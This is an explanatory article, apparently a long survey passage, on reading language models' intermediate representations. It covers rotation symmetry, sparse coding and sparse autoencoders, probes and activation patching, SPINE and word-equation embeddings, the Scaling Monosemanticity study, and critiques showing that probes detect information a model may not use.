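# Interpretable intermediate representations in language models: what reading them explains and what it does not

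## What an intermediate representation is and why it is hard to read

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To get from the text to the probabilities, it computes a long series of vectors (lists of numbers), which are its intermediate representations. Nobody designs these vectors. They result from training, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) until the predictions are good.

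Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have worked for decades on making such vectors readable, and many of them think that readable vectors help people understand the model. Others reply that people can read a representation without being able to explain the model. A third group would judge each partial reading by what people can do with it. These groups disagree partly about facts and partly about what "understanding" means.

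### One sentence through a model

A tokenizer splits a text such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the number is the index of one row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the vector the network starts with at that position.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest as a running sum. Each position has one vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the feedforward block. The attention heads weigh the vectors at this position and earlier ones and add the result to the stream, so information about "France" can reach the position of "is". The feedforward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the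 vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by another matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the "neurons".

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three items, with scores of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "London", the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

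The vector at "is" changes a great deal as it passes through the model's layers. It starts as the embedding of "is", which is the same in any sentence, and ends as a vector from which the model can predict "Paris". Interpretability researchers want to read the vectors in between. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google in which each of these vectors has 2,304 entries. The vectors are dense, meaning that nearly every entry is non-zero. A person who sees that entry 1,106 is 0.73 learns almost nothing about what the vector represents, and practice would not help much.

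### Why a single entry usually means nothing by itself

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP (2021)*, a survey, notes that the embeddings of words with positive sentiment may lie close together, but for reasons of linear algebra, it is unlikely that any single dimension represents positive sentiment.

Suppose a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ takes in a vector $z$ and puts out $Wz$. Let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors about the origin and leaves their lengths and angles alone. Multiplying by its transpose $R^\top$ turns them back, so $R^\top R$ has no effect. Now rotate every $z$, and replace $W$ with $WR^\top$. The layer computes

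$$(WR^\top)(Rz) = W(R^\top R)z = Wz.$$

Nearly every number in the representation has changed, and every output is the same as before.

Here it is in two dimensions. Let the first entry of $z$ track sentiment and the second entry past tense, and let the layer have the weights $W = (3 \;\; 1)$. Take the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad WR^\top = (1 \;\; 3).$$

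| Word | $z$ | Output $Wz$ | Rotated vector $Rz$ | Output of the changed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loved | (2, 1) | 7 | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.4 + 6.6 = 7 |
| loves | (2, 0) | 6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 |
| hated | (−2, 1) | −5 | (−2.0, −1.0) | −2.0 − 3.0 = −5 |

Before the rotation, "loved" and "loves" have the same first entry because they have the same sentiment. Afterwards they have no entry in common, because each entry mixes sentiment with tense. The first, for example, is 0.6 times sentiment minus 0.8 times tense. The rotation destroys no information. Sentiment now lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and for "loved" the sum 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 gives back the original 2. But someone who inspects the entries one by one will not find it, and if only the output matters, there is no reason to prefer the original version to the rotated one.

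*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning (2026)* generalizes this point by dividing a model into two parts, one that produces a representation and one that turns it into an output. The model's input-output behaviour determines a property of the representation only if every admissible pair of parts with that behaviour shares the property. "Entry 1 tracks sentiment" fails this test in the table above. If the input-output behaviour doesn't determine a property, neither does the value of the training loss.

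For word embeddings the freedom is even larger. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, points out that methods such as word2vec train one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts. The training objective usually depends only on the dot products between the two sets, so it does not change if the word vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse. Even if the cosines between words, the usual measure of similarity, must also be preserved, the vectors can still be rotated or reflected.

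Zobnin then trained two models with the same settings on the Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each component. The leading components of the two models shared far more of these words after he rotated each model onto its principal axes than they did in the raw coordinates. So if a raw component has a meaning, it may not keep that meaning when the model is trained again. He also proposed scoring each component by how far similar words have similar values on it, and showed that the total over all components is the same under every rotation. By this measure, a rotation that makes some components more readable must make others less readable.

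The argument also holds for the residual stream of a full transformer, despite the nonlinear steps. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix without changing the model's output. One rotates the embeddings, undoes the rotation where each block takes its input, applies it again where the block writes its output, and undoes it before the final scores. If the normalization between blocks is RMSNorm, it only rescales a vector by its length, so rotating before or after it gives the same result. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the remedy, which is to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

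Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a working model. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), and a random rotation changed the loss by less than a different random seed would.

The neurons inside the feedforward block are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For "hated", ReLU turns the original vector (−2, 1) into (0, 1) and the rotated vector (−2.0, −1.0) into (0, 0), and no later matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (0, 1). Ferrando and colleagues infer that neurons are more likely than other entries to mean something on their own. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which many researchers attribute to superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than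 it has entries.

The other qualification is that the entries of a trained model's stream are not perfectly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that in a model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread thinly over all of them. The team ruled out normalization as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the computation. The extreme values disappeared from the stream, and these models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a model does not need them there. The rotation argument shows only that an entry *need not* have a meaning, and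 a claim that a particular entry has one requires separate evidence.

### Sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

If the axes that come with the vector are no good, one can look for better ones. Sparse coding does this by writing a dense vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z \approx c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_m d_m.$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, $m$ is usually larger than the number of entries in $z$, and most of the weights $c_j$ are zero. The list of weights is the sparse code. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as two alternating steps. The first step holds the dictionary of directions fixed and finds, for each vector, the code that minimizes the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The second step holds the codes fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce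 the error, keeping every direction at length one.

The penalty breaks the rotational symmetry, as Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In the earlier example, the vector for "loves" is (2, 0), and its entries add up to 2 in absolute value. Rotating it to (1.2, 1.6) preserves its length, but its entries then add up to 2.8 and neither is zero. If the data contain properties that mostly occur a few at a time, most choices of axes give codes with many nonzero entries, and the penalty favours the axes that give fewer. This approach assumes that the data have such properties. Even if this holds, the order of the directions is arbitrary, and the method cannot separate two properties that always occur together.

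Finding the best code for each vector from scratch is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a shortcut: a small network that produces the code in one step. Its encoder and decoder are

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\hat z$ is the rebuilt vector, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Each entry of $c$ is a latent. Training minimizes

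$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with the number $\lambda$ setting how much sparsity counts.

A small case can be done by hand. Let the dictionary have three directions in two dimensions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder take the dot product of $z$ with each direction, multiply by 5 and subtract 8, and let the decoder have no constant. Then encode $z = (1.3, 1.5)$:

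- The dot products are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98.
- Five times these, minus 8, gives −1.5, −0.5 and 1.9.
- ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (0, 0, 1.9).
- The decoder rebuilds 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52).

The rebuilt vector is off by (0.16, −0.02), a squared error of 0.026. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.19 and the loss is 0.216. The code (1.3, 1.5, 0) rebuilds $z$ exactly, but its penalty is 0.28, so its loss is 0.28. The objective therefore favors using one latent instead of two, at the expense of a little accuracy.

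Another way to make the code sparse is to drop the penalty, keep only the $k$ largest entries, and set the rest to zero. In the example, $k = 1$ gives the same code. Balagansky and colleagues used this rule, among others, on vectors of 2,304 entries from Gemma-2 2B, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents and $k$ of 32, 64 or 128. At $k = 32$, fewer than one latent in two thousand is active on a given token. Sparse codes of this general kind go back to the 2010s, when a system called SPINE used them for word embeddings.

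Two numbers describe such a code. L0 is the count of its non-zero entries. If the method keeps the $k$ largest, L0 is simply $k$; with a penalty it varies from token to token, and people report the average. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original vectors that the rebuilt ones capture:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z - \hat z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means that the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. One SAE that Balagansky and colleagues trained had an explained variance of about 0.86 with 64 active latents, so it missed about 14 percent of the variation.

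### Probes and interventions

An SAE produces candidate directions without a target property, whereas a probe is trained to detect a property the researcher has chosen, such as sentiment or part of speech. The researcher collects vectors from texts with known labels and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. In the rotated table above, a probe could compute 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second and label the word positive if the sum is above zero, which classifies all three words correctly. The rotation makes the table hard to read entry by entry, but it doesn't hinder the probe, because training can find whichever combination of entries is needed.

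In an intervention, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes. Removing the sentiment direction from the rotated vector for "loved" changes it from (0.4, 2.2) to (−0.8, 0.6) and lowers the layer's output from 7 to 1. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements for an activation as zeros, an average over many inputs, the value from a noisy copy of the input, or the value from a different input. They warn that zeros and noise can push a model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Another intervention, steering, adds a multiple of some direction to the vector.

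Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, we can run the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the France run into the Italy run, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Zhao gives a way to measure this shift. Suppose the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" is 4 in the France run, −2 in the Italy run, and 2.5 in the patched Italy run. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6-point gap, or 75 percent.

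### Four things that "understanding a model" can mean

One way to understand a model is to name what its representations encode, such as a direction that tracks sentiment or one that tracks past tense. This takes only a reliable correlation, which a probe can find. *Use and usability (2026)*, which compares how several disciplines use the word "representation", places this at its Level 1, where an internal state carries information about something, whether or not anything uses that information. It also observes that neuroscientists who find such a correlation often go on to imply that other brain regions use the information. It is just as tempting to infer that a language model uses the information a probe finds in it.

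Knowing what information a vector encodes doesn't establish which of it the model uses. If the layer in the table has the weights (0 1) instead of (3 1), it responds to tense alone. The vectors are the same, so the probe for sentiment still gets every word right, but removing sentiment from the vector no longer changes any output. *Representation in large language models (2025)* discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's proposal that an activation pattern represents a property only if the system uses that information to perform the task, and objects that a definition tied to one task is less general, since a verdict about one task may not hold for another. Whether or not use is part of the definition, a claim about use has to be tested with an intervention.

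Knowing a network's computation means knowing its steps, such as how earlier layers compute sentiment from the words and what later layers do with it. Someone can know that a layer uses sentiment without knowing those steps. According to Zhao, a mechanistic explanation should identify particular parts of the network, describe how they fit together, hold on new examples and pass tests by intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* uses a small causal model of the task whose variables correspond to parts of the network. In its example, a network judges whether items stand in the same relation, and one variable represents whether two faces show the same expression. When the corresponding part of the network treats two different expressions as the same, that error helps explain a wrong answer.

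Lastly, a reader may want to predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Klindt and colleagues suggest testing understanding by giving people a task that requires it. For language, their standard task is word intrusion, in which people pick the odd one out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". When the related words are those with the highest values on one dimension of a representation, success shows that people can see what the words have in common. This tests whether people can name the dimension. To test prediction, a researcher would give people an unseen text and ask them what the model will output.

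Prediction does not require the other three, since a person who has watched a model answer ten thousand questions may guess the next answer well without examining its internals. Knowing a computation also does not guarantee that we can predict everything the model does. Zhao notes that an explanation always covers some behaviour on some range of inputs, so a correct account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts may not explain how it answers factual questions.

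## The case that a readable representation explains the model

Whatever a language model does with a text, it does through the vectors it computes from that text. People who want these vectors to be readable start from this fact, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model computes its output from its intermediate representations, so anything about the input that affects the output has to pass through them.
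2. A model can represent a great many features, but only a few of them apply to any one input.
3. A method that looks for sparse codes can therefore recover the features from the dense vectors.
4. Once people have named the features, they know what the model has learned, and the features active on a particular input show why the model gave the output it did.

The first step is true of any neural network. The claims that few features apply to each input and that sparse methods find them are about data and training, and they could turn out to be false. The last step depends on what counts as an explanation. Klindt and colleagues defended a version of the argument in 2025. They trace it to a 1989 analysis of word co-occurrence and see a growing consensus that sparse codes make neural representations easier to interpret. Most of the early evidence concerns word embeddings.

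### Property lists and sparse word vectors

Part of the case for few features comes from psychology. In feature-norming studies, people list the properties of various concepts. According to *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017), they name a few characteristic properties, and the lists for different concepts overlap little. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. A vector that resembles such a list would have few non-zero entries and no negative ones. These studies are evidence about how people describe things, but they leave open whether trained vectors have a similar structure.

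In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding, a method for making word vectors that are both sparse and non-negative. They took a table recording how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and factored it into a dictionary and a set of sparse codes with no negative entries. Non-negativity matters because positive and negative entries can cancel, whereas without negative entries, each active entry adds something to the description. As Klindt and colleagues recount, the new vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as those from singular value decomposition, a standard factorization with neither constraint. On a test of interpretability, precision rose from 46.33 to 92.33 percent.

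Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, showed that one could do something similar with existing word vectors, without going back to the text. They pointed out that linguists' theories of word meaning sort words into discrete classes, and that dense vectors look nothing like these classes. They applied sparse coding to four sets of vectors, making each code ten or twenty times longer than the original vector. GloVe vectors, a widely used set with 300 entries per word, became codes with 3,000 entries, of which 91 percent were zero.

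That still leaves about 270 non-zero entries per word, hardly fewer than before. One of the other sets went from 48 entries per word to 960, of which 93 percent were zero, so an average word had about 67 non-zero entries, more than the original 48. "Sparse" in this work therefore refers to the share of zeros, and the description of a single word did not get much shorter. But each dimension now applied to a small fraction of the vocabulary, which makes its top words more likely to have something in common.

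People found the new dimensions easier to read. In a word intrusion test with three judges, accuracy rose from 57 percent on the original vectors to 71 percent on the sparse ones. The sparse vectors also worked better as inputs to other systems. Their average score across the four sets and seven tasks, which included classifying sentiment and questions, was 75.2, compared with 71.0 for the original vectors. Replacing every non-zero entry with 1, which turns each vector into a literal list of properties, raised the average by another 0.6 points.

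### How SPINE makes a code sparse

Subramanian and colleagues used a small neural network in place of sparse coding. Its layout is that of the sparse autoencoder described above, with a code $Z$ of 1,000 entries for each word vector $X$ of 300. They trained it on 15,000 frequent words, adding noise to the inputs so that the code would not depend on small details. The loss has three terms,

$$L = \mathrm{RL} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{ASL} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{PSL}.$$

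RL, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared error of the rebuilt vectors. The other two terms are

$$\mathrm{ASL} = \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_X \sum_h Z_h (1 - Z_h),$$

where $h$ runs over the entries of the code, $\rho_h$ is the average value of entry $h$ over all $N$ words, and $\rho^*$ is a target, which they set to 0.15. The average sparsity loss, ASL, penalizes an entry whose average exceeds the target.

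ASL alone does not produce zeros. Across twenty words, an entry with the value 0.15 for every word has the same average as an entry with the value 1 for three words and 0 for the other seventeen. ASL is zero in both cases, and the usual penalty on the sum of the values is also the same, since both sum to 3. But the partial sparsity loss, PSL, is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for the first entry and 0 for the second, because $Z(1-Z)$ is zero only at 0 and 1. Adding PSL gave codes that were 22 percent sparser on GloVe and 67 percent sparser on word2vec at a similar reconstruction loss.

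PSL makes sense only for values between 0 and 1. Above 1 the product turns negative, so training could lower the loss without limit by making the activations larger. The encoder therefore ends in a capped ReLU, which outputs 1 for any input above 1. A sigmoid also stays between 0 and 1, but it never outputs exactly 0.

### The word intrusion test

To test whether people could read the result, the SPINE team picked the four words with the highest values on each dimension and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension and the top tenth of another. In an example from Faruqui and colleagues, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Someone guessing at random would pick the intruder 20 percent of the time.

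Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 dimensions from each kind of vector, asked three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each question, and took the majority answer. For comparison, they included the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, with its code length set to 1,000 to match their own.

| Vectors | Precision (%) | At least two workers agree (%) | All three agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
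| GloVe | 22.97 | 76 | 22 |
| Sparse coding of GloVe | 28.18 | 74 | 21 |
| SPINE on GloVe | 68.35 | 83 | 47 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 77 | 18 |
| Sparse coding of word2vec | 41.75 | 79 | 28 |
| SPINE on word2vec | 74.83 | 91 | 48 |

People looking at a GloVe dimension did barely better than chance, which fits the rotation argument. Their agreement with each other is less informative than it looks, because people sometimes see the same pattern in a list of unrelated words. All three workers agreed on 22 percent of the GloVe questions, far above the 4 percent expected if each had guessed independently among the five words. But at least two agreed on 76 percent of the questions, and the majority was right on only 23 percent, so on more than half of them two or more workers chose the same wrong word.

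The sparse coding method scored far worse here than the 71 percent its inventors, Faruqui and colleagues, had reported. They had tested the dimensions with the largest variance and averaged the accuracy of individual judges, whereas the SPINE team sampled dimensions at random and took a majority vote. Faruqui and colleagues had also tuned their settings on word similarity. The SPINE team tuned theirs on an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgements, so they were partly tuning for what the test measures. Scores from different papers therefore aren't comparable, and SPINE's lead over the older method may be partly due to this tuning. Its lead over the original vectors is more than 45 points, which is too large to dismiss as an effect of tuning.

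SPINE's dimensions also look better than GloVe's on inspection. One of the leading GloVe dimensions for "internet" has the top words "thousands, residents, palestinian, police", while a corresponding SPINE dimension has "windows, users, user, software, server". Separate SPINE dimensions capture different senses of "remote", one with "villages" and "hamlet" and another with "button" and "click".

SPINE's downstream results were mixed, although the abstract claims that it outperforms the popular embeddings. SPINE vectors built from GloVe did better than the originals on six of seven tasks, including question classification, where accuracy rose from 82.8 to 88.2 percent. Those built from word2vec did better on only three, and correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 68.42 to 62.79 percent.

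The team also reports that codes with 2,000 or more entries were easier to interpret but much worse on the tasks. They note that, in the extreme case, every word could have its own dimension. Such a code would be perfectly readable but would contain nothing about what the words mean. So even people who hold this view cannot aim for readability alone.

### Why a classifier's weights need named dimensions

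*SPINE* makes the most explicit link between reading a representation and explaining a model, near the end of the paper. Many networks finish with a linear layer followed by a softmax. For each class, the linear layer multiplies every entry of the last representation by a weight and adds up the products, so the entries with large positive or negative weights most affect the predicted class. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that explaining a prediction requires knowing which concepts the heavily weighted entries stand for.

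The argument is a good one for a layer whose score is exactly the sum of the products of its weights and the representation's entries. A list of the largest products leaves out only small contributions, and there is no further computation to describe. But the list does not show what the entries mean, so the explanation can go further only if the dimensions are readable. It stops, for example, at a large weight on the GloVe dimension whose top words include "thousands, residents, palestinian, police". In a deep network, the argument covers only the final step. It does not explain how earlier layers arrived at the representation, and the SPINE paper leaves codes for several hidden layers to future work.

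Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, carried this out with dimensions that come with names. Earlier methods learned a dictionary and left people to work out what its directions meant. Templeton used the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the dictionary, so that each entry of the code belongs to a word. Eleven further directions stand for grammatical properties; the direction for nouns, for example, is the average of all noun vectors. Templeton subtracted these directions from the other dictionary vectors, since otherwise grammar would leak into every dimension. Each word then becomes an equation with about 20 terms. For "carbon", the largest non-grammatical terms are

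$$\text{carbon} \approx 0.79\,\text{nitrogen} + 0.30\,\text{fossil} + 0.13\,\text{wood} + 0.11\,\text{global} + 0.10\,\text{atoms} + \dots$$

with smaller amounts of "aluminum", "greenhouse", "forestry" and "sink". Other equations contain terms that are harder to account for. The one for "roundabout" consists mostly of "bypass", "roadway" and "plaza" but also has a little "clumsy", and the one for "autistic" subtracts a quarter of "papal".

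Templeton then trained a linear classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using a less sparse version of the codes. The largest weights were −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible", +150 for "fabulous" and −140 for "dull". The classifier adds up the codes of all the words in a review, so these weights apply to concepts, and a review can score on "dreadful" without containing the word. Suppose the summed code has 0.02 on "dreadful", 0.01 on "fabulous" and nothing else, and the classifier has no constant term. The log-odds of a positive review are then −157 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.01 = −1.64, which corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent. The representation explains the output here because each concept's contribution can be calculated. Accuracy was 87.5 percent, against 85.4 percent with the original dense vectors, so using the readable codes did not reduce accuracy in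 this case.

Even so, a dimension's name alone could be misleading. The first weight in the ranking that made no obvious sense was the 24th, +74 for "shall". Templeton concluded from that dimension's top words, "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", that it tracks a formal, slightly archaic tone that angry reviewers seldom adopt. In a classifier of questions, the largest weight for questions that ask for a person was −77 for "wonder". That dimension represented words such as "how" and "why" but not "who", and Templeton suspected that it was mostly noise.

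On the word intrusion test, people found the intruder 31 percent of the time with the dense vectors, 80 percent with the word equations, and 84 percent when they also saw the dimension's name. The sparse coding of Faruqui and colleagues reached 77 percent this time. Much of the gain therefore comes from sparsity, and only a little from the names.

The tradeoff was a drop in accuracy, from 88 percent to 20, on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what". Templeton also acknowledged that the field had no framework for what it means for a word embedding to be interpretable, and no way to measure interpretability in the models that people build on top of the embeddings, where it matters most.

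### Superposition

The vectors inside a language model can represent far more than word meanings, and two hypotheses connect them to the older work. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

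A two-dimensional example is the easiest way to see how this could work and why it requires sparsity. Three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, each represent a feature, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. (A space with thousands of dimensions has a huge number of directions whose dot products are much closer to zero.) Reading a feature from a vector means taking the vector's dot product with the feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

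- If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.
- If the first two are active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The readings pick out the right two features but give half their true values.
- If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

So two entries can hold three features as long as the features rarely occur together. If real models do this, there is a new reason to use sparse methods. In the work on word vectors, sparsity made codes easier for people to read. Under the superposition hypothesis, the features are already sparse, and a sparse code separates the features that share entries.

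### Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published the best-known application of this idea, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The same team had found readable latents in a one-layer transformer eight months earlier, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

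They took vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract features, and trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They used the loss described above, but multiplied each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its dictionary direction. Without this change, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code any sparser. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

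The team looked for two kinds of evidence that a latent's label is accurate. They first tested specificity, meaning that the concept is present in the text when the latent is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating texts per latent fitted the label, on a scale from 0 to 3. They did this for four latents chosen because they were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences. Texts with strong activations fitted the label well, and those with weak activations fitted it less well. Whether a latent is active whenever its concept is present was harder to measure. As a basic check, the team confirmed that the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

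Naming a latent can take a lot of work. One latent was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function, so it could have tracked Python, spelling mistakes or something broader. The team found it active on the same mistake in C and Scheme but inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

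The second kind of evidence comes from intervention. Templeton and colleagues fixed latents at artificial values while the model ran. With the error latent at three times its highest natural value, the model answered a correct piece of code with an invented error message. With the latent at a large negative value, it ignored a real bug and gave the result that the correct code would have produced. Another latent is active on functions that perform addition, including those that do so only by calling another function. When the team forced this latent to be active on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the result as 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

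This goes much further than word intrusion. The team named each latent by looking at texts where it is active, and the names then correctly predicted the effect of switching it on in a text where it was inactive. However, the team often needed values several times higher than any that occur naturally, and a direction can have a dramatic effect at such values without mattering much in ordinary use. The evidence is stronger for the addition latent, because it was also among the ten latents with the largest estimated contribution when the model worked through an addition function without intervention.

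To check whether the SAE had found something new, the team compared its latents with the model's neurons. For 82 percent of the latents they tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Randomly chosen latents were also clearly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. This comparison does not rule out that an SAE would find equally readable latents in a network with random weights.

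The argument changed with the move to large models. Templeton's film review classifier computed its output from the sparse code, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet computes its output from the dense vector, and the SAE's code is an approximation that researchers make afterwards. Named features can therefore explain an output only if the approximation includes whatever the model uses, and up to 35 percent of the variance was missing from it. The team wrote that it had no rigorous way to tell whether its latents faithfully capture the model's computations. It also warned against reading much into the latents it had found for deception and power-seeking, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

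### A current statement of the view

Klindt and colleagues try to give the argument a theoretical basis. They first argue that networks represent features linearly. In one demonstration, they gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's vectors and absent in the raw pixels.

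They also appeal to a theorem about networks trained for classification. If the task depends on every feature, no two combinations of features produce the same vector, and training reaches the best possible solution, then the mapping from features to vectors must be linear. They say the theory applies to both language and images. One can treat next-word prediction as classification with one class per vocabulary item, but no language model reaches the best possible solution, and it is unclear how much of the result holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

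The next part of their case rests on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one. If few enough features are active at a time, sparse coding can recover all the features, though not their order. The three directions in the plane are a small example.

Finally, their argument uses word intrusion scores as evidence both that the codes are readable and that the method has found the network's own features. Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so the codes cannot be compared with them directly, and the scores are used instead. The scores are much weaker evidence for the second claim, because a method that favours tidy groups of inputs could score well whether or not the network represents those groups.

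## The case that a readable representation is not yet an explanation

Critics of this argument mostly accept that people can read some of what a representation contains. They reject the argument's last step, which is to infer the reason for the output from the names of the active features.

### Information that the model ignores

Take a classifier of film reviews with two hidden units. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the review contains the word "great" and 0 otherwise. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if the review contains a number. The output layer computes

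$$\text{score} = 4h_1 + 0h_2 - 2,$$

and the logistic function, the two-class version of softmax, turns the score into the probability that the review is positive.

| Review | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great film | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| A great film, 10 out of 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Dull | 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Dull, 2 out of 10 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

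A probe for numbers can be accurate on every review by copying the second unit. The unit has one clear meaning that people could easily name. But its output weight is zero, so changing its value would not change any prediction. Someone who attributes the second review's score to "great" and "10 out of 10" is wrong to include the rating. This is an easy mistake because a person judging the review would use the rating too.

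Training can leave such a unit in place. While the output weight is zero, the loss does not depend on the unit, so training does not change how the network computes it. If numbers are equally common in good and bad reviews, whether or not the reviews contain the word "great", a small change to the output weight would not lower the loss.

In this model, anyone can see from the weight that the unit does nothing, but a deep network has no single weight to check because a vector passes through many nonlinear layers.

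Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks encode properties that their task does not require. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help with the task on this set, because it never varies. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the full data of equal size. They then probed the sentence vectors for each property on separate data in which it does vary, where guessing is right half the time. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence:

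| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network. Much of the information it picked up came from the GloVe vectors that the network started with. When the team initialized the network with random word vectors instead and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

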